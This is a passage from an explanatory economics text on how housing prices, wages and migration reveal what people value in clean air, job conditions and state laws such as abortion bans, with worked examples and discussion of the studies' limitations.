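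- A city's place in the rollout depended on its location, its administrative rank and titles it had received before the programme. Its recent population, output and emissions didn't predict when it would join.
- Disclosure had no clear effect on the pollution itself, or on local services, industry or government spending. The air had not measurably changed, only what people could find out about it.
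- The effect disappeared when the economists assigned cities to the three waves at random, or pretended that disclosure had come one or two years later.
- They found a similar pattern with a different source of variation in pollution, a long-standing policy of free coal heating for cities north of the Huai River.

The checks can't show exactly what people learned. The media reported the readings widely, so residents may have discovered that their air was dirtier or fine particles more harmful than they had thought, or both. The model assumes that only their beliefs about the amount of pollution changed. On that assumption, the price before disclosure reflected a ÷ (a + b), or 51 percent, of the real value.

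This percentage is very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 324 yuan for the rise in price and roughly −860 to 1,200 yuan for the starting price. The data therefore support the finding that the price rose, but we can't determine from them whether it doubled or started near zero.

Even 336 yuan may be too low. Publishing the readings helped people recognise a difference between cities, but the hukou rules still made it hard to move. The last incomes in the data are also from 2015, only about a year after the third wave of disclosure.

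Misinformation can also make the hedonic price too high. If residents believed their air was more dangerous than it was, they would demand too much compensation for breathing it. The same problem can arise when people compare two chatbot answers and can't check which is accurate.

### Why polluted places can look desirable

The conventional method often gives a negative value for clean air, as it did for Freeman and colleagues. In *Pricing Neighborhood Amenities*, Bell, Calder-Wang and Zhong (2023) plotted American home prices against air quality and found that prices were mostly higher where the air was worse. They reasoned that polluted places must have other attractions that the data don't measure.

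Suppose a city has 10 more units of pollution than a country town, and each unit takes $1,000 off the price of a house. The city also has better jobs, shops and hospitals, which add $30,000. A house there then sells for $20,000 more than the same house in the country. An economist who sees only prices and pollution will conclude that buyers pay $2,000 for each additional unit of dirt. In general,

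estimated price of pollution = true price + (value of one unit of quality × change in quality per unit of pollution).

In the example, this is −$1,000 + $3,000 = $2,000. If the omitted qualities are valuable enough, the estimate has the wrong sign even though every buyer prefers clean air.

Researchers usually try to correct for this by comparing places that are similar in other ways, for example by controlling for household income. But income is only a rough measure of how good a place is, so the estimated effect of pollution still includes some of the effect of unmeasured quality.

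In *Measuring Housing Quality Using Revealed Preference* (2026), the same three economists measured quality by where people move. They adapted PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links between them, to changes of address on American tax returns. A county ranks highly if it attracts people from other counties, especially highly ranked ones.

Simply adding this ranking as a control variable wasn't enough, because it is also an imperfect measure. Bell and colleagues therefore turned the calculation round and used price and pollution to predict the ranking:

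ranking score = k + m × price + n × pollution.

They then looked for combinations of price and pollution that gave the same predicted score. If two counties have equal scores and the dirtier one is cheaper, the discount is the price of its extra pollution. In this linear version, the price of one unit of pollution is −n ÷ m. Random errors in the ranking average out as long as they are unrelated to pollution among places of equal quality.

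The table gives their results for 2019 as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in house prices that goes with 1 percent more pollution.

| How the economists allowed for the quality of a place | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.146 |
| Income as a control variable | +0.038 |
| Migration ranking as a control variable | +0.076 |
| Income, with the calculation turned round | −0.079 |
| Migration ranking, with the calculation turned round | −0.406 |

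In 2005, the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone published well-known estimates based on differences in how strictly the Clean Air Act regulated similar places. Their elasticities ranged from −0.20 to −0.35, and the last figure in the table is statistically indistinguishable from that range. Bell and colleagues concluded that ordinary housing data can give sensible prices for clean air without a natural experiment.

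The agreement is encouraging but fairly loose. Chay and Greenstone studied suspended particles, while the newer figure is for an index of five pollutants. Only 1,063 counties had readings for that index, so the economists estimated the rest from other counties' readings. The result also depends heavily on the measure of quality, since using income instead gave an elasticity only a fifth as large. If people move partly to find cleaner air, the ranking's errors may be related to pollution after all.

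In a commentary, *Discussion of "Measuring Housing Quality Using Revealed Preference"*, Krimmel pointed out that the ranking uses only moves that people made. Strict limits on building keep many people out of San Francisco, so the city's rank understates how many people want to live there. Distance has a similar effect, and people also tend to follow relatives to the same cities for decades. The ranking therefore deals with unmeasured quality by using data that moving costs have already distorted.

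### What remains of the threefold gap

Bayer and colleagues got $149 with the choice model and $55 with the other method, and better measures of place quality don't explain the difference. Both figures already relied on pollution from distant sources as an instrument to keep local conditions out of the estimate. Without that instrument, the choice model's figure was only $69, so unmeasured quality mattered a great deal.

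The elasticity of −0.406 isn't directly comparable with the $149 either, because it describes house prices rather than willingness to pay. In Bayer and colleagues' conventional model, the corresponding elasticity was −0.63, which they multiplied by housing's share of income, about one-fifth, to get $55. The same conversion would turn −0.406 into about $35. The comparison is rough because the pollutants and decades differ, but it gives no reason to think the gap is smaller than Bayer and colleagues found.

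Natural experiments that measure only prices can't settle how much people value clean air, because moving costs can hold prices down however accurately economists measure them. Bayer and colleagues put Chay and Greenstone's comparable figure at $22.

House prices therefore quite likely understate the value of clean air, at least where cleaner cities have to attract people from elsewhere. The factor of three is less certain, because it depends on how well one model captures people's reasons for staying near home. A stronger test would need moving to become easier or harder while the air stayed the same, as might happen if China relaxed its hukou rules in some cities before others.

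## Job conditions that workers value and wages do not show

House prices understate the value of clean air partly because moving to a cleaner city is costly. Wages can understate the value of job conditions for a similar reason. A worker who dislikes her job can leave it only when another employer offers her a better one, which may take years. Economists have looked for other ways to measure what job conditions are worth, and they often find large values where wages show little or none.

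In the United States, about 40 percent of direct moves between employers are to lower-paying firms (Isaac Sorkin, 2018). Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, takes this as a sign that people change jobs for more than money. A move to a lower-paying firm isn't always a pay cut, since the worker may get a better position there, and some moves may be involuntary. Even so, 40 percent is hard to explain if workers care only about pay.

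### Why bad jobs often pay less

In theory, a job with worse conditions pays more than a similar job with better ones. Economists have looked for these pay differences, called compensating differentials, by comparing the wages of people whose jobs differ in some condition. Mas reviewed the results and concluded that this method has generally failed to produce reliable estimates of what workers want.

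In experiments, workers are willing to give up about 8 percent of their pay to work from home. But people who work from home earn about 10 percent more than others with similar education, occupations and industries. Taken alone, that wage difference would suggest that employers have to pay people extra to work from home.

An obvious explanation is that people who work from home are more skilled in ways the data don't measure. However, the economists Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington found that when a firm offers the option, its less productive workers are more likely to take it. Mas therefore looks to differences between firms. Productive firms share some of their profits with their staff, recruit abler people and also offer better conditions. In simplified form, his calculation is

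measured effect = true effect + effect of who chooses home working + effect of the kind of firm.

The measured effect is +0.10 and the true effect is −0.08, a difference of 0.18. Since the second term is negative, the third term must be at least 0.18. Mas calculates that firms offering home working would have to be at least 21 percent more productive than other firms to produce such a gap.

Danger at work raises the same difficulty. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* finds that safer jobs generally pay more, even after economists control for the skills they can observe. Mas describes a 2018 study by Kurt Lavetti and Ian Schmutte that used unusually good records of workplace deaths. The table shows how the study's estimate changed with the statistical controls. The last column converts each estimate into a value per death prevented, using an illustrative salary of $50,000 a year. For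 example, an estimate of 0.17 means about $8,500 a year in extra pay for each of 1,000 workers among whom one more death is expected each year, or $8.5 million in total.

| What the estimate allows for | Change in log wage per additional death per 1,000 workers a year | Implied value of preventing one death |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 | −$9.0 million |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | +0.279 | $14.0 million |
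| The above, and each worker's fixed characteristics | +0.037 | $1.9 million |
| Fixed characteristics of workers, employers and their match | +0.17 | $8.5 million |

Comparing the same worker's pay across jobs should remove the effect of skill, but it cut the estimated wage premium for danger from 0.279 to 0.037. Lavetti and Schmutte say this is probably because jobs at the bottom of the job ladder are dangerous, unpleasant and badly paid, so people who move up gain both safety and pay. A substantial premium returned only when they also accounted for differences between employers.

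American regulators use such estimates to decide how much to spend on saving lives. In a 2003 report for the Environmental Protection Agency, Dan Black and colleagues found that small changes in method could change the estimates greatly and that many were negative. Estimates from wages can also be too high. Kyle Greenberg and colleagues studied whether American soldiers re-enlisted at different bonuses and levels of danger, and got values of only $700,000 to $1 million per death prevented, compared with the $9.6 million the Department of Transportation was using in 2015. However, soldiers may mind danger less than most people do.

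Employers can also respond to a change in one condition by changing others. Suppose a factory becomes safer and its managers then introduce shifts that the workers dislike. The job as a whole is no better, so the wage may not fall, and an economist who looks only at wages would conclude that workers place no value on safety. Mas cites a study of safety inspections in which as much as 40 percent of what workers gave up for safer work was fringe benefits rather than wages.

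The theory fits the evidence better in the few cases where economists can rule out most of these problems. Scott Stern compared the job offers that each newly qualified biologist in his sample received at the same time, and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. The pattern disappeared when he compared offers between biologists, because the most sought-after candidates got both more freedom and more money. After Germany banned smoking indoors, daily earnings in small, short-term jobs in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5 percent, as expected if cleaner air made the work more attractive.

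### When better offers are rare

Search frictions are the time, effort and luck it takes to find a job. Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009), in *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, examined how these frictions keep wages from reflecting what workers value. They used surveys that followed workers in eight European countries over several years and recorded their satisfaction with five features of their jobs besides pay, including the type of work and job security. Their model separated job changes that workers chose from those they had to make, for example after losing a job.

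Bonhomme and Jolivet inferred from workers' moves between jobs that workers strongly prefer good conditions, especially job security. But these preferences did not lead to significant pay differences across jobs at a single point in time. In the researchers' simulations of labour markets where changing jobs was easier, compensating differentials (higher pay for worse conditions) appeared only when frictions were extremely low.

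Suppose, for example, that every worker would give up $3,000 a year for a secure job. Jobs pay either $42,000 or $38,000, and either kind may be secure or insecure, so there are four kinds of job. Each worker starts in a random job and later gets one random offer. In one group of 16 workers, everyone can refuse the offer and keeps whichever job is better, while in another group of 16, everyone has lost the first job and must take the offer. If every combination of first job and later offer occurs once in each group, the workers end up as follows.

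| Job | Worth to the worker | Workers who could refuse | Workers who had to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, $42,000 | $45,000 | 7 | 4 |
| Insecure, $42,000 | $42,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Secure, $38,000 | $41,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Insecure, $38,000 | $38,000 | 1 | 4 |

In the group that could refuse, the average wage is $40,800 in secure jobs and about $41,330 in insecure ones. The difference is only $533, although everyone would pay $3,000 for security. Many people are in insecure jobs because they haven't had a better offer, not because of the money. Combining this group with the other, as an ordinary wage survey would, shrinks the difference to $127.

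If offers came every day, workers in insecure jobs would leave at once. Their employers would have to pay an extra $3,000 to make an insecure job as attractive as a secure one. When offers are rare, an employer loses only a few people a year and can replace them with others who have no better choice.

The moves still contain evidence of what workers want. The second group had to accept whatever came, so its jobs show that all four kinds of offer were equally common. Workers in the first group ended up in secure jobs more often than in insecure jobs with the same pay, so security must be worth something to them. But more of them hold the insecure job at $42,000 than the secure one at $38,000, which suggests that security is worth less than $4,000. An economist could narrow this estimate with a wider range of wages.

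Bonhomme and Jolivet's method, as Mas explains it, uses forced moves in much the same way. Surveys record the offers that people accepted but not the ones they turned down. The economists therefore used forced moves to estimate what offers were available, and calculated

chance of accepting an offer = overall chance of accepting × (share of such jobs among accepted offers ÷ share among all offers).

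In the example, six of the 16 workers who could refuse the second offer accepted it because it was better, and three of those six moved to a secure job at $42,000. Such jobs made up a quarter of all offers. The chance that a worker would accept such an offer was therefore 6/16 × (1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 75 percent. Repeating this calculation for every combination of pay and conditions shows how much extra pay makes up for a worse condition.

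The estimate assumes that forced moves reflect the offers that employed people get. This assumption fails if employers make worse offers to people who have just lost their jobs. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of conditions, since a well-paid worker may feel more positive about everything at work.

In 1994, Timothy Gronberg and Robert Reed proposed a simpler method, which estimates the value of job conditions from how long people stay in their jobs. If another $1,000 a year reduces the chance of quitting by one percentage point and a secure contract reduces it by three, security is worth about $3,000 a year. One study using this method found that workers valued avoiding an hour of commuting at half their hourly wage. Mas reports that estimates from job changes are generally larger than those from wages. The method fails if a condition affects quitting for some other reason. Working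 from home, for instance, may make it easier to look for another job.

### Ranking firms by who joins and who leaves

Economists can also use job changes to value a whole firm. Suppose 30 workers move from firm A to firm B in a year and 10 move the other way. Under the exponential choice rule,

value of B − value of A = ln(30 ÷ 10) = 1.1.

Mas identifies this as the Bradley–Terry model but does not mention its use in reward models. A worker who leaves job A for job B provides the same kind of evidence as a person who prefers answer B to answer A.

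Most pairs of firms never exchange any workers, so Sorkin combined all of a firm's arrivals and departures in one equation:

exp(value of a firm) = arrivals, each weighted by exp(value of the firm they left) ÷ departures.

Sorkin's ranking of firms gives more weight to workers who arrive from highly ranked firms, just as Bell and colleagues' migration ranking of American counties gives more weight to people who arrive from highly ranked counties. An early version of Sorkin's study covered 1.5 million firms and 100 million workers, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do compensating differentials play a key role in boosting inequality?* (2015).

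The simple count can mislead because people can only join firms that make them an offer. If A and B were the same size but B made three times as many offers, the flows of 30 and 10 would mean workers liked the two firms equally. To estimate how many offers each firm made, Sorkin used the number of people it hired who had not been working.

This ranking doesn't use wage data, so economists can compare it with wages. If two firms are equally attractive and one pays $5,000 less, its other conditions must be worth about $5,000 more to workers. The usual explanation for why some firms pay more is that search frictions allow some jobs to be better overall. Sorkin found that differences in conditions were at least as important. Both exist at once, so simple wage comparisons miss the extra pay that compensates for worse conditions. A firm with excellent conditions may pay less than its overall attractiveness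 would suggest and still pay more than a bad employer.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes everyone ranks firms the same way, apart from random personal differences. Another is that records of job changes don't show why people moved, as Bick, Dias da Silva and Weißler point out. Some workers search because they want better pay, and others because they expect to lose their job.

Working out which conditions make a firm attractive is even harder. Lorenzo Lagos compared changes in firms' rankings with changes in their union contracts. Workers seemed to value paid leave for events such as marriages and deaths at 7.8 percent of wages, which is plausible, but the estimate for a clause requiring 30 days' notice of holiday dates was minus 5.1 percent. Workers are unlikely to give up wages to avoid such notice, so the clause probably tends to come with something else they dislike. Mas suggests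 that workers don't value clauses that mainly create paperwork for employers, which might explain a value of zero but not a negative one.

### Choosing between two jobs

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by choosing the jobs and setting the wages at random. Collis and Van Effenterre (2025), in *Workplace Hostility*, used this approach to study how people treat each other at work, which wage data rarely cover. Their 2,048 participants were students, recent graduates and alumni of a large Canadian university. Each saw 13 pairs of imaginary jobs and chose one from each pair.

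The jobs differed in whether the work was partly from home, whether people worked in teams, and pay, which ranged from 75 to 125 percent of a realistic salary for the participant. They also came with short reviews, based on real ones from job websites, that described the workplace as inclusive or excluding, friendly or aggressive, and strict or tolerant about sexual harassment. A job with a clearly better atmosphere never paid more than the other, so that participants had to choose between atmosphere and money.

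Collis and Van Effenterre then fitted the exponential choice rule to the answers. If b is the value of a good condition and g is the value of a unit of log pay, the share of pay that someone would give up for the condition is

1 − exp(−b ÷ g).

If b is 0.15 times g, for example, the person would give up about 14 percent of their pay. The estimates were

- 14 percent of pay for an inclusive workplace
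- 19 percent for one without aggression
- about 30 percent for one with zero tolerance of sexual harassment
- 7 percent for working partly from home.

Women would give up 34 percent of their pay to avoid a workplace that tolerated harassment, and men 20 percent. The gap between men and women was smaller for inclusion and aggression.

Two years later, the economists looked up the students' jobs and pay. Students in jobs that the economists classed as typically female had been willing to give up 32 percent of pay to avoid harassment, compared with 22 percent among those in typically male jobs. Students who had thought themselves at above-average risk of harassment were earning about 10 percent less than the others. This pay gap was similar after adjusting for gender and field of study, and in a separate comparison that adjusted for grades.

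This pattern suggests that some people avoid better-paid work because they expect to be harassed there. It isn't proof, because students who worry about harassment may differ in other ways that affect their careers. Most of the salary figures were also estimates based on job title and industry, so they measure the kind of job people got more than their actual pay.

The answers also showed that women would give up 10 percent of their pay for hybrid work when the workplace tolerated harassment, but only 5.7 percent when it did not. The difference was borderline statistically significant. If it is real, an economist who saw women accept lower pay to work from home might attribute the whole pay cut to convenience, when women accepted part of it to avoid harassment.

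### Whether hypothetical choices exaggerate

It costs nothing to turn down an imaginary salary. People may also want to give answers that make them look good, especially about harassment.

Mas and Amanda Pallais tested the first objection in a study published in 2017, using a real application process for call-centre jobs. Applicants chose between a standard office job and an alternative such as working from home, and Mas and Pallais set the difference in pay at random. Someone who chooses to work from home for 5 percent less pay must value it at 5 percent of pay or more. Because the difference varied, they could estimate both the average value and how values varied across applicants.

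In one experiment, job applicants were willing to give up 7.8 percent of their pay to work from home, compared with 8.4 percent in a survey about imaginary jobs. In a later experiment, unemployed applicants valued their free time at 60 percent of the wage, compared with 61 percent in the matching survey. Mas argues that such surveys work because people make similar decisions throughout their careers, whereas many survey questions about nature involve decisions people don't make regularly.

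The experiment also showed how much workers' average valuation of a job condition can differ from the marginal worker's, which should set wages in a competitive market. Only about 10 percent of people worked from home at the time. If they were the people who valued it most, the marginal worker would have valued it at 21 percent of pay, and home working should have lowered wages by about that much. But as Mas noted, people who worked from home earned more.

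These tests are good evidence that surveys can measure how much workers value their hours and place of work. They are weaker evidence about harassment, because no one could ethically offer applicants a real job in which they would be harassed. Collis and Van Effenterre looked for signs that people were exaggerating. They told 41 percent of participants, truthfully, that their answers would help the university plan its careers programmes, and this group answered very similarly to the rest. They also asked participants to guess how many others would choose an aggressive workplace with higher pay. The average guess was 62 percent, and the true figure was 55 percent. The gap might have been wider if people had been hiding a much greater willingness to accept hostility.

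The wording of the choice may affect these estimates more than dishonesty does. *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market* (Folke and Rickne, 2022) reports an experiment in which about 4,000 employed people in Sweden valued avoiding a workplace with harassment at about 10 percent of pay, a third of the Canadian figure. The Swedish participants compared that workplace with one they had no information about, while the Canadians' alternative had zero tolerance for harassment. The Canadian description of harassment was arguably also more severe. When Collis and Van Effenterre approximated the Swedish design with their Canadian data, they got comparable results. Their 30 percent is therefore the value of moving from a very bad workplace to a very good one, and most real choices between jobs offer a smaller improvement.

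In the Canadian sample, only 9 percent of the people invited responded, and more than two-thirds of the participants were women. Reweighting the alumni to resemble Canadian graduates as a whole hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for bias if those who replied were more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

### Whether employers pay for the risk of harassment

If workers would give up 10 percent of their pay to avoid harassment, workplaces where it is common should have to pay more. Folke and Rickne combined a large Swedish survey on working conditions with official wage records. Women reported more harassment in mostly male workplaces, where wages were relatively high, and men reported more in mostly female workplaces, where wages were low. An economist who studied only women might therefore conclude that employers were paying extra for the risk, while one who studied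 only men would find lower wages where the risk was higher.

In an article for VoxEU, Folke and Rickne described a better comparison, both between firms and among similarly qualified people in the same firm. They found no sign that people at higher risk of harassment received extra pay. If anything, these people earned less than their colleagues of the opposite sex. People who had been harassed were also twice as likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs or to intend to quit. Folke and Rickne took this as further evidence against compensation, but it is weaker than the wage comparison, because even if everyone at risk received fair extra pay, those who were then harassed would be unhappier than those who were not.

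One reason for the missing pay may be that employers can hire people who aren't at risk of the harassment. FREE Policy Briefs' *Discrimination in Work Conditions* reports that participants in the Swedish experiment valued avoiding harassment at 17 percent of pay when the victim was of their own sex, and at 6 percent when the victim was of the opposite sex. A firm where men harass women could therefore fill its vacancies by offering men a 6 percent premium, or less if applicants hadn't heard about the problem, rather than the 17 percent that would attract women.

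Harassment affected where people worked. Three years after the survey, women who reported it were about 5 percentage points more likely than other women to have left their workplace. Stockholm University's *Sexual harassment causes more gender segregation in jobs and larger wage inequality* (2022) reports that these women were also more likely to leave for companies with fewer men and lower pay. In wage data alone, such a move looks like a mistake or a lack of ambition.

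The American economist Joni Hersch found that jobs with a higher risk of sexual harassment do pay more. *Compensating Differentials for Sexual Harassment* (Hersch, 2011) measured risk by the number of formal complaints to federal and state agencies, separately for men and women in each industry and age group. Among women, annual complaints ranged from about 4 per 100,000 workers in education and health to 71 in mining. Women in jobs with average risk earned about 25 cents an hour, or 1.5 percent, more than similar women in jobs with no risk. For men, the difference was about 50 cents an hour, although they made far fewer complaints.

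Hersch (2018), in *Valuing the risk of workplace sexual harassment*, later found that only white women received the premium, and put its value at about $7.6 million per complaint. This is compatible with a premium of 25 cents an hour because complaints are rare. In the 2011 data, 25 cents an hour comes to about $500 a year for full-time work, and dividing that by the average risk of 8.6 complaints per 100,000 women gives nearly $6 million per complaint. More than 90 percent of victims never make a formal report, so each complaint also represents many incidents missing from the data.

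The 1.5 percent premium is for an average risk of harassment, while the Swedish value of 10 percent is for a workplace where harassment is known to have happened, so the two don't directly contradict each other. At the Swedish value, a 1.5 percent premium would fairly compensate a worker for a 15 percent chance of ending up in such a workplace.

It is less certain that the premium compensates workers for harassment at all. Hersch compared whole industries, and industries such as mining and education differ in many ways that affect pay. The 2011 study controlled for occupation and the share of women in the industry, but not for physical danger or firms' profits. The result for men also raises doubt, because it implies that one more complaint per 100,000 workers raises men's pay ten times as much as women's. Hersch suggests that men may complain only about especially serious cases. The Swedish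 study is probably the better test because it compared people within the same firm, though it can't show what American employers do.

If Hersch's premium is real, nonwhite women could mind harassment as much as other women do and still not receive it, because they may have fewer other job offers or less information about which employers to avoid. Hersch notes that earlier studies also found no extra pay for nonwhite workers in jobs with a high risk of injury or death.

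## Reproductive rights and other laws in rents, wages and migration

People who want the protection of another state's employment law usually have to move there, as they would for its air or schools. Malani (2008) therefore proposed in *Valuing Laws as Local Amenities* that economists value laws from housing costs and wages, as they already did with lakes and parks. Economists have since applied a similar idea to the abortion bans that American states began to enforce in 2022.

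### Adding rents and wages

Researchers usually judge a law by the behaviour that lawmakers hoped to change. For example, they ask whether longer prison sentences reduce murders. Malani proposed a different measure, the same sum that put a value on living by the sea in the two-town example:

value of a law to a resident = rise in housing costs + fall in wages.

Over a longer period, builders add homes and firms add jobs, which weakens both changes. Malani then recommended using the total value of residential land, because the supply of land can't grow.

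Higher rents and lower wages show how much people would give up to prevent murders, at least for the marginal mover, while a count of murders prevented does not. They can also reflect effects that researchers wouldn't think to measure. A public register of sex offenders, for example, might reassure parents and let other residents express their outrage, but it also takes up police time, and all of this affects how much people want to live in the state. Because every estimate is in dollars, lawmakers could compare a gun law with a school law, although one changes deaths and the other test scores.

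Malani noted that landowners collect much of the value of a popular law, even if lawmakers meant it to help tenants. Landowners can benefit from waste clean-ups in the same way.

Malani argued that a law can change prices even if hardly anyone moves to another state because of it, since owners can raise their asking prices as soon as they expect buyers to value the law. Some people, such as new graduates, are also about to move anyway. A law worth $500 to them might decide which of two states they choose, although it would not persuade a settled family to spend thousands of dollars on a move.

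The method doesn't suit every law. A tax amnesty for existing residents gives outsiders no reason to come, so it barely affects prices. A law that makes a car factory more efficient may help drivers all over the country, who don't have to live near the factory to benefit.

### Estimates for thirteen laws

Malani tried the method on 13 kinds of state law, using about 312,000 survey records of rented homes and 156,000 of workers' weekly pay between 1981 and 1999. He compared changes in rent and pay in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that did not. Several of the laws limited employers' usual freedom to dismiss workers without giving a reason. The table shows five of the results. The total is the change in rent minus four times the change in weekly pay, calculated before rounding.

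| Law | Monthly rent | Weekly pay | Implied monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissal in bad faith | −$75 | +$13 | −$128 |
| No dismissal that breaks an implied contract | −$12 | +$11 | −$57 |
| No dismissal for reasons that violate public policy | −$42 | −$13 | +$9 |
| Health insurers must cover diabetes care | +$11 | −$10 | +$52 |
| No-fault car insurance | +$21 | −$3 | +$34 |

The third row shows why both the housing and labor markets matter. Rents and pay both fell. The $42 monthly fall in rents would alone suggest that people disliked the law, but combined with the fall in pay it gives a small positive value that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

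Only the first two totals in the table were statistically significant even at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 13 laws. Malani thought −$128 was too large to be believable but could find no error that explained it. The results for diabetes cover also conflict, because rents and wages imply that residents gained $52 a month, while owners' estimates of their homes' value fell by about $15,000. Malani offered the estimates to demonstrate the method, not to judge any law.

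### Rents after the Dobbs decision

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended nearly 50 years of federal protection for abortion. Thirteen states began to enforce near-total bans immediately or soon afterwards. Another 24 states and the District of Columbia continued to allow abortion at least until a fetus could survive outside the womb. In *The Market Value of Reproductive Rights*, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2026) compared housing in the two groups.

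They used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, which they had also used in an earlier study of migration, *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025). It gives each comparison area a weight, chosen so that the weighted average followed the same trend as the ban states before Dobbs. Rents in the comparison areas can be higher or lower throughout, because only the trend has to match. The method also gives less weight to unusual earlier periods, such as the first months of the pandemic. The estimate is then

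effect of the bans = change in ban states − weighted change in comparison areas.

For example, if rents rose 1.0 percent in the ban states and 3.2 percent in the comparison areas, the effect would be −2.2 percentage points.

Dench and colleagues applied this to rent and home-value indices from the property website Zillow and to vacancy rates from the Census Bureau. They estimated that the bans lowered rents by an average of 2.2 percent between July 2022 and June 2025, and by 4.0 percent in the last year of that period. The rental vacancy rate rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and by 1.8 points in the last year. These increases are large compared with the usual vacancy rate, which Econofact's summary of the research, *Do State Abortion Bans Affect Housing Markets?* (2026), gives as 5 to 7 percent.

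The estimates for home values were in the same direction but less precise. Econofact attributes this to tenants being able to move more cheaply and quickly than owners. Another possible reason is that house prices, unlike rents, reflect buyers' expectations about the future. Buyers who expect a ban to end soon will lower their offers by less.

The results depend on the assumption that rents in both groups would have kept following the same trend without the bans. Rents had moved largely in parallel until Dobbs, even during the pandemic. A building boom in the ban states would also lower rents and leave more homes empty, but the economists report that their findings hold after allowing for changes in housing supply. The influence of other laws is harder to rule out. If states that banned abortion also passed other laws that some people disliked, the estimate could include the effects of those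 laws too.

The study also leaves out wages, which are the other half of Malani's sum. If employers in the ban states had to raise pay to attract staff, the fall in rents understates how much the marginal mover dislikes the bans. If pay fell instead, the fall in rents overstates that dislike.

The Center for Reproductive Rights, a group that campaigns for abortion access, helped fund the migration study. According to the news site Common Dreams, the economists adapted the housing paper from one they had prepared for the same group. In a press release, *New Storytelling Series Reveals How Abortion Bans are Driving Families, Workers*, the group used the findings to argue that bans make states less competitive. The group's involvement is a good reason to want a replication by economists without ties to it, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

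### Leaving a state and staying away from it

The migration study used mail-forwarding requests to the US Postal Service. In the year after Dobbs, the bans reduced state populations by an estimated 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter, counting both people who left and people who didn't come. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.9, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The estimated effect was larger for people moving alone (15.5 per 10,000 non-family households) than for families (6.3 per 10,000 family households), perhaps because people who live alone tend to be younger and find it easier to move.

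In the latest quarter, the estimated loss was 4.9 people per 10,000. At that quarterly rate, a state would lose about 1 percent of its population over five years. Yet in a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 that Dench and colleagues cite, 62 percent said they probably or definitely would not live in a state that banned abortion. They could have said this without exaggerating, because many already lived elsewhere and had no plans to move to such a state, and those who lived in one may have had a job or family there.

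The migration figures offer a rough check on the housing results. A loss of 4.9 people per 10,000 in each of the 12 quarters to June 2025 would total about 0.6 percent of the population. If a third of households rent, and everyone lost was a renter, that would empty about 1.8 percent of rental homes. The measured rise in vacancies was the same size, so it is plausible only if nearly all the missing residents would have been renters.

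States had also restricted abortion in milder ways before Dobbs. In *Migration Responses to State Abortion Policy*, Molina, Siegal and Choi (2026) studied gestational limits, which forbid most abortions after a set week of pregnancy. Only one state had a 20-week limit in 2006, but 19 did by 2019. Molina and colleagues modelled the number of people moving between each pair of states, allowing for unemployment, voting and racial composition.

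They found that a 20-week limit reduced the number of people moving into a state by roughly 6.5 to 9 percent. It had no detectable effect on the number leaving, and a 24-week limit had no detectable effect on either. This fits Malani's point about people who are moving anyway, since they can avoid a state with little extra effort. Residents who disliked the limits may also have protested or voted against them instead of leaving.

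People's own need for an abortion can't fully explain the results, because men and women responded similarly and the effect was also large for women aged 65 and over. Molina and colleagues suggest that some people want to live where the law matches their beliefs. About 7 million Americans a year moved between states in that period, or roughly 55 per 10,000 residents each quarter, so a fall of 6.5 to 9 percent is about 3.5 to 5 people per 10,000. That is similar to the estimated effect of a total ban, although a 20-week limit forbids far fewer abortions, which also suggests that people were responding to more than their own need. They may have taken the limit as a sign of a state's politics, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. Controlling for gun laws, health insurance policy and other abortion rules hardly changed the results.

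Abortion law is a minor consideration for most people who move. Redfin's *More Than Half of U.S. Homebuyers and Sellers Want to Live Somewhere* reports an August 2022 survey of about 1,000 people who had recently bought a home or planned to buy or sell one. Sixteen percent called abortion law an important factor in where to live, and 1 percent called it the most important, while 59 percent called the cost of living important. Even so, a minority can shift rents if enough of them are choosing between similar states.

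### What a 2.2 percent fall in rents measures

On a home that rents for $1,500 a month, 2.2 percent is $33. That figure doesn't measure what the average resident would pay to keep abortion legal, partly because opponents and supporters of the bans push rents in opposite directions. In Redfin's survey, 52 percent preferred or insisted on a place where abortion was fully legal, and 23 percent preferred or insisted on avoiding one.

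Suppose that these shares apply to 100 households choosing between two states, one with a ban, and that each household with a preference would pay $100 a month to satisfy it. If people also have strong personal reasons for choosing one state or the other, the rent gap will settle near the average of their valuations:

(52 × $100 − 23 × $100) ÷ 100 = $29.

Three-quarters of the households care about the law, and each of them cares more than three times as much as one would infer from the rent gap. If supporters and opponents had been equal in number, the gap would have been zero.

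People with more money also have more influence on rents. A cleaner who earns $30,000 a year and a surgeon who earns $300,000 may feel equally strongly about a law and be willing to give up 1 percent of their income for it, but that is $300 for the cleaner and $3,000 for the surgeon. Malani tried to correct for this by giving tenants with lower incomes more weight, but some of the results became hard to believe. For example, the estimated effect of limiting damages for pain and suffering went from a 2 percent fall in rents to a rise of more than 25 percent.

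Children, prisoners and soldiers usually can't choose where they live, so their wishes affect rents only if someone else acts on them, as parents may do for a child. An abortion ban directly affects a pregnant 15-year-old, but she can't rent a flat in another state. Opponents of abortion would add that the unborn have no influence on rents either.

The rent gap also shrinks when people can get what they want without moving. Myers, Dench and Pineda-Torres (2025), in *The Road Not Taken*, studied how a ban's effect on births depends on the distance to the nearest clinic in another state and on whether it has appointments. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 1 percent chance each year of needing to travel to such a clinic, and that the trip would cost her $1,500. If cost is her only concern, avoiding the ban is worth $15 a year to her, however much she values being able to get an abortion. Pills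 that a doctor in another state prescribes online could reduce the figure further. But *The Impact of Abortion Bans on Short-Term Housing Needs* points out that people with few resources may be unable to travel at all. A ban may affect them most, and they have the least money to bid for a home elsewhere.

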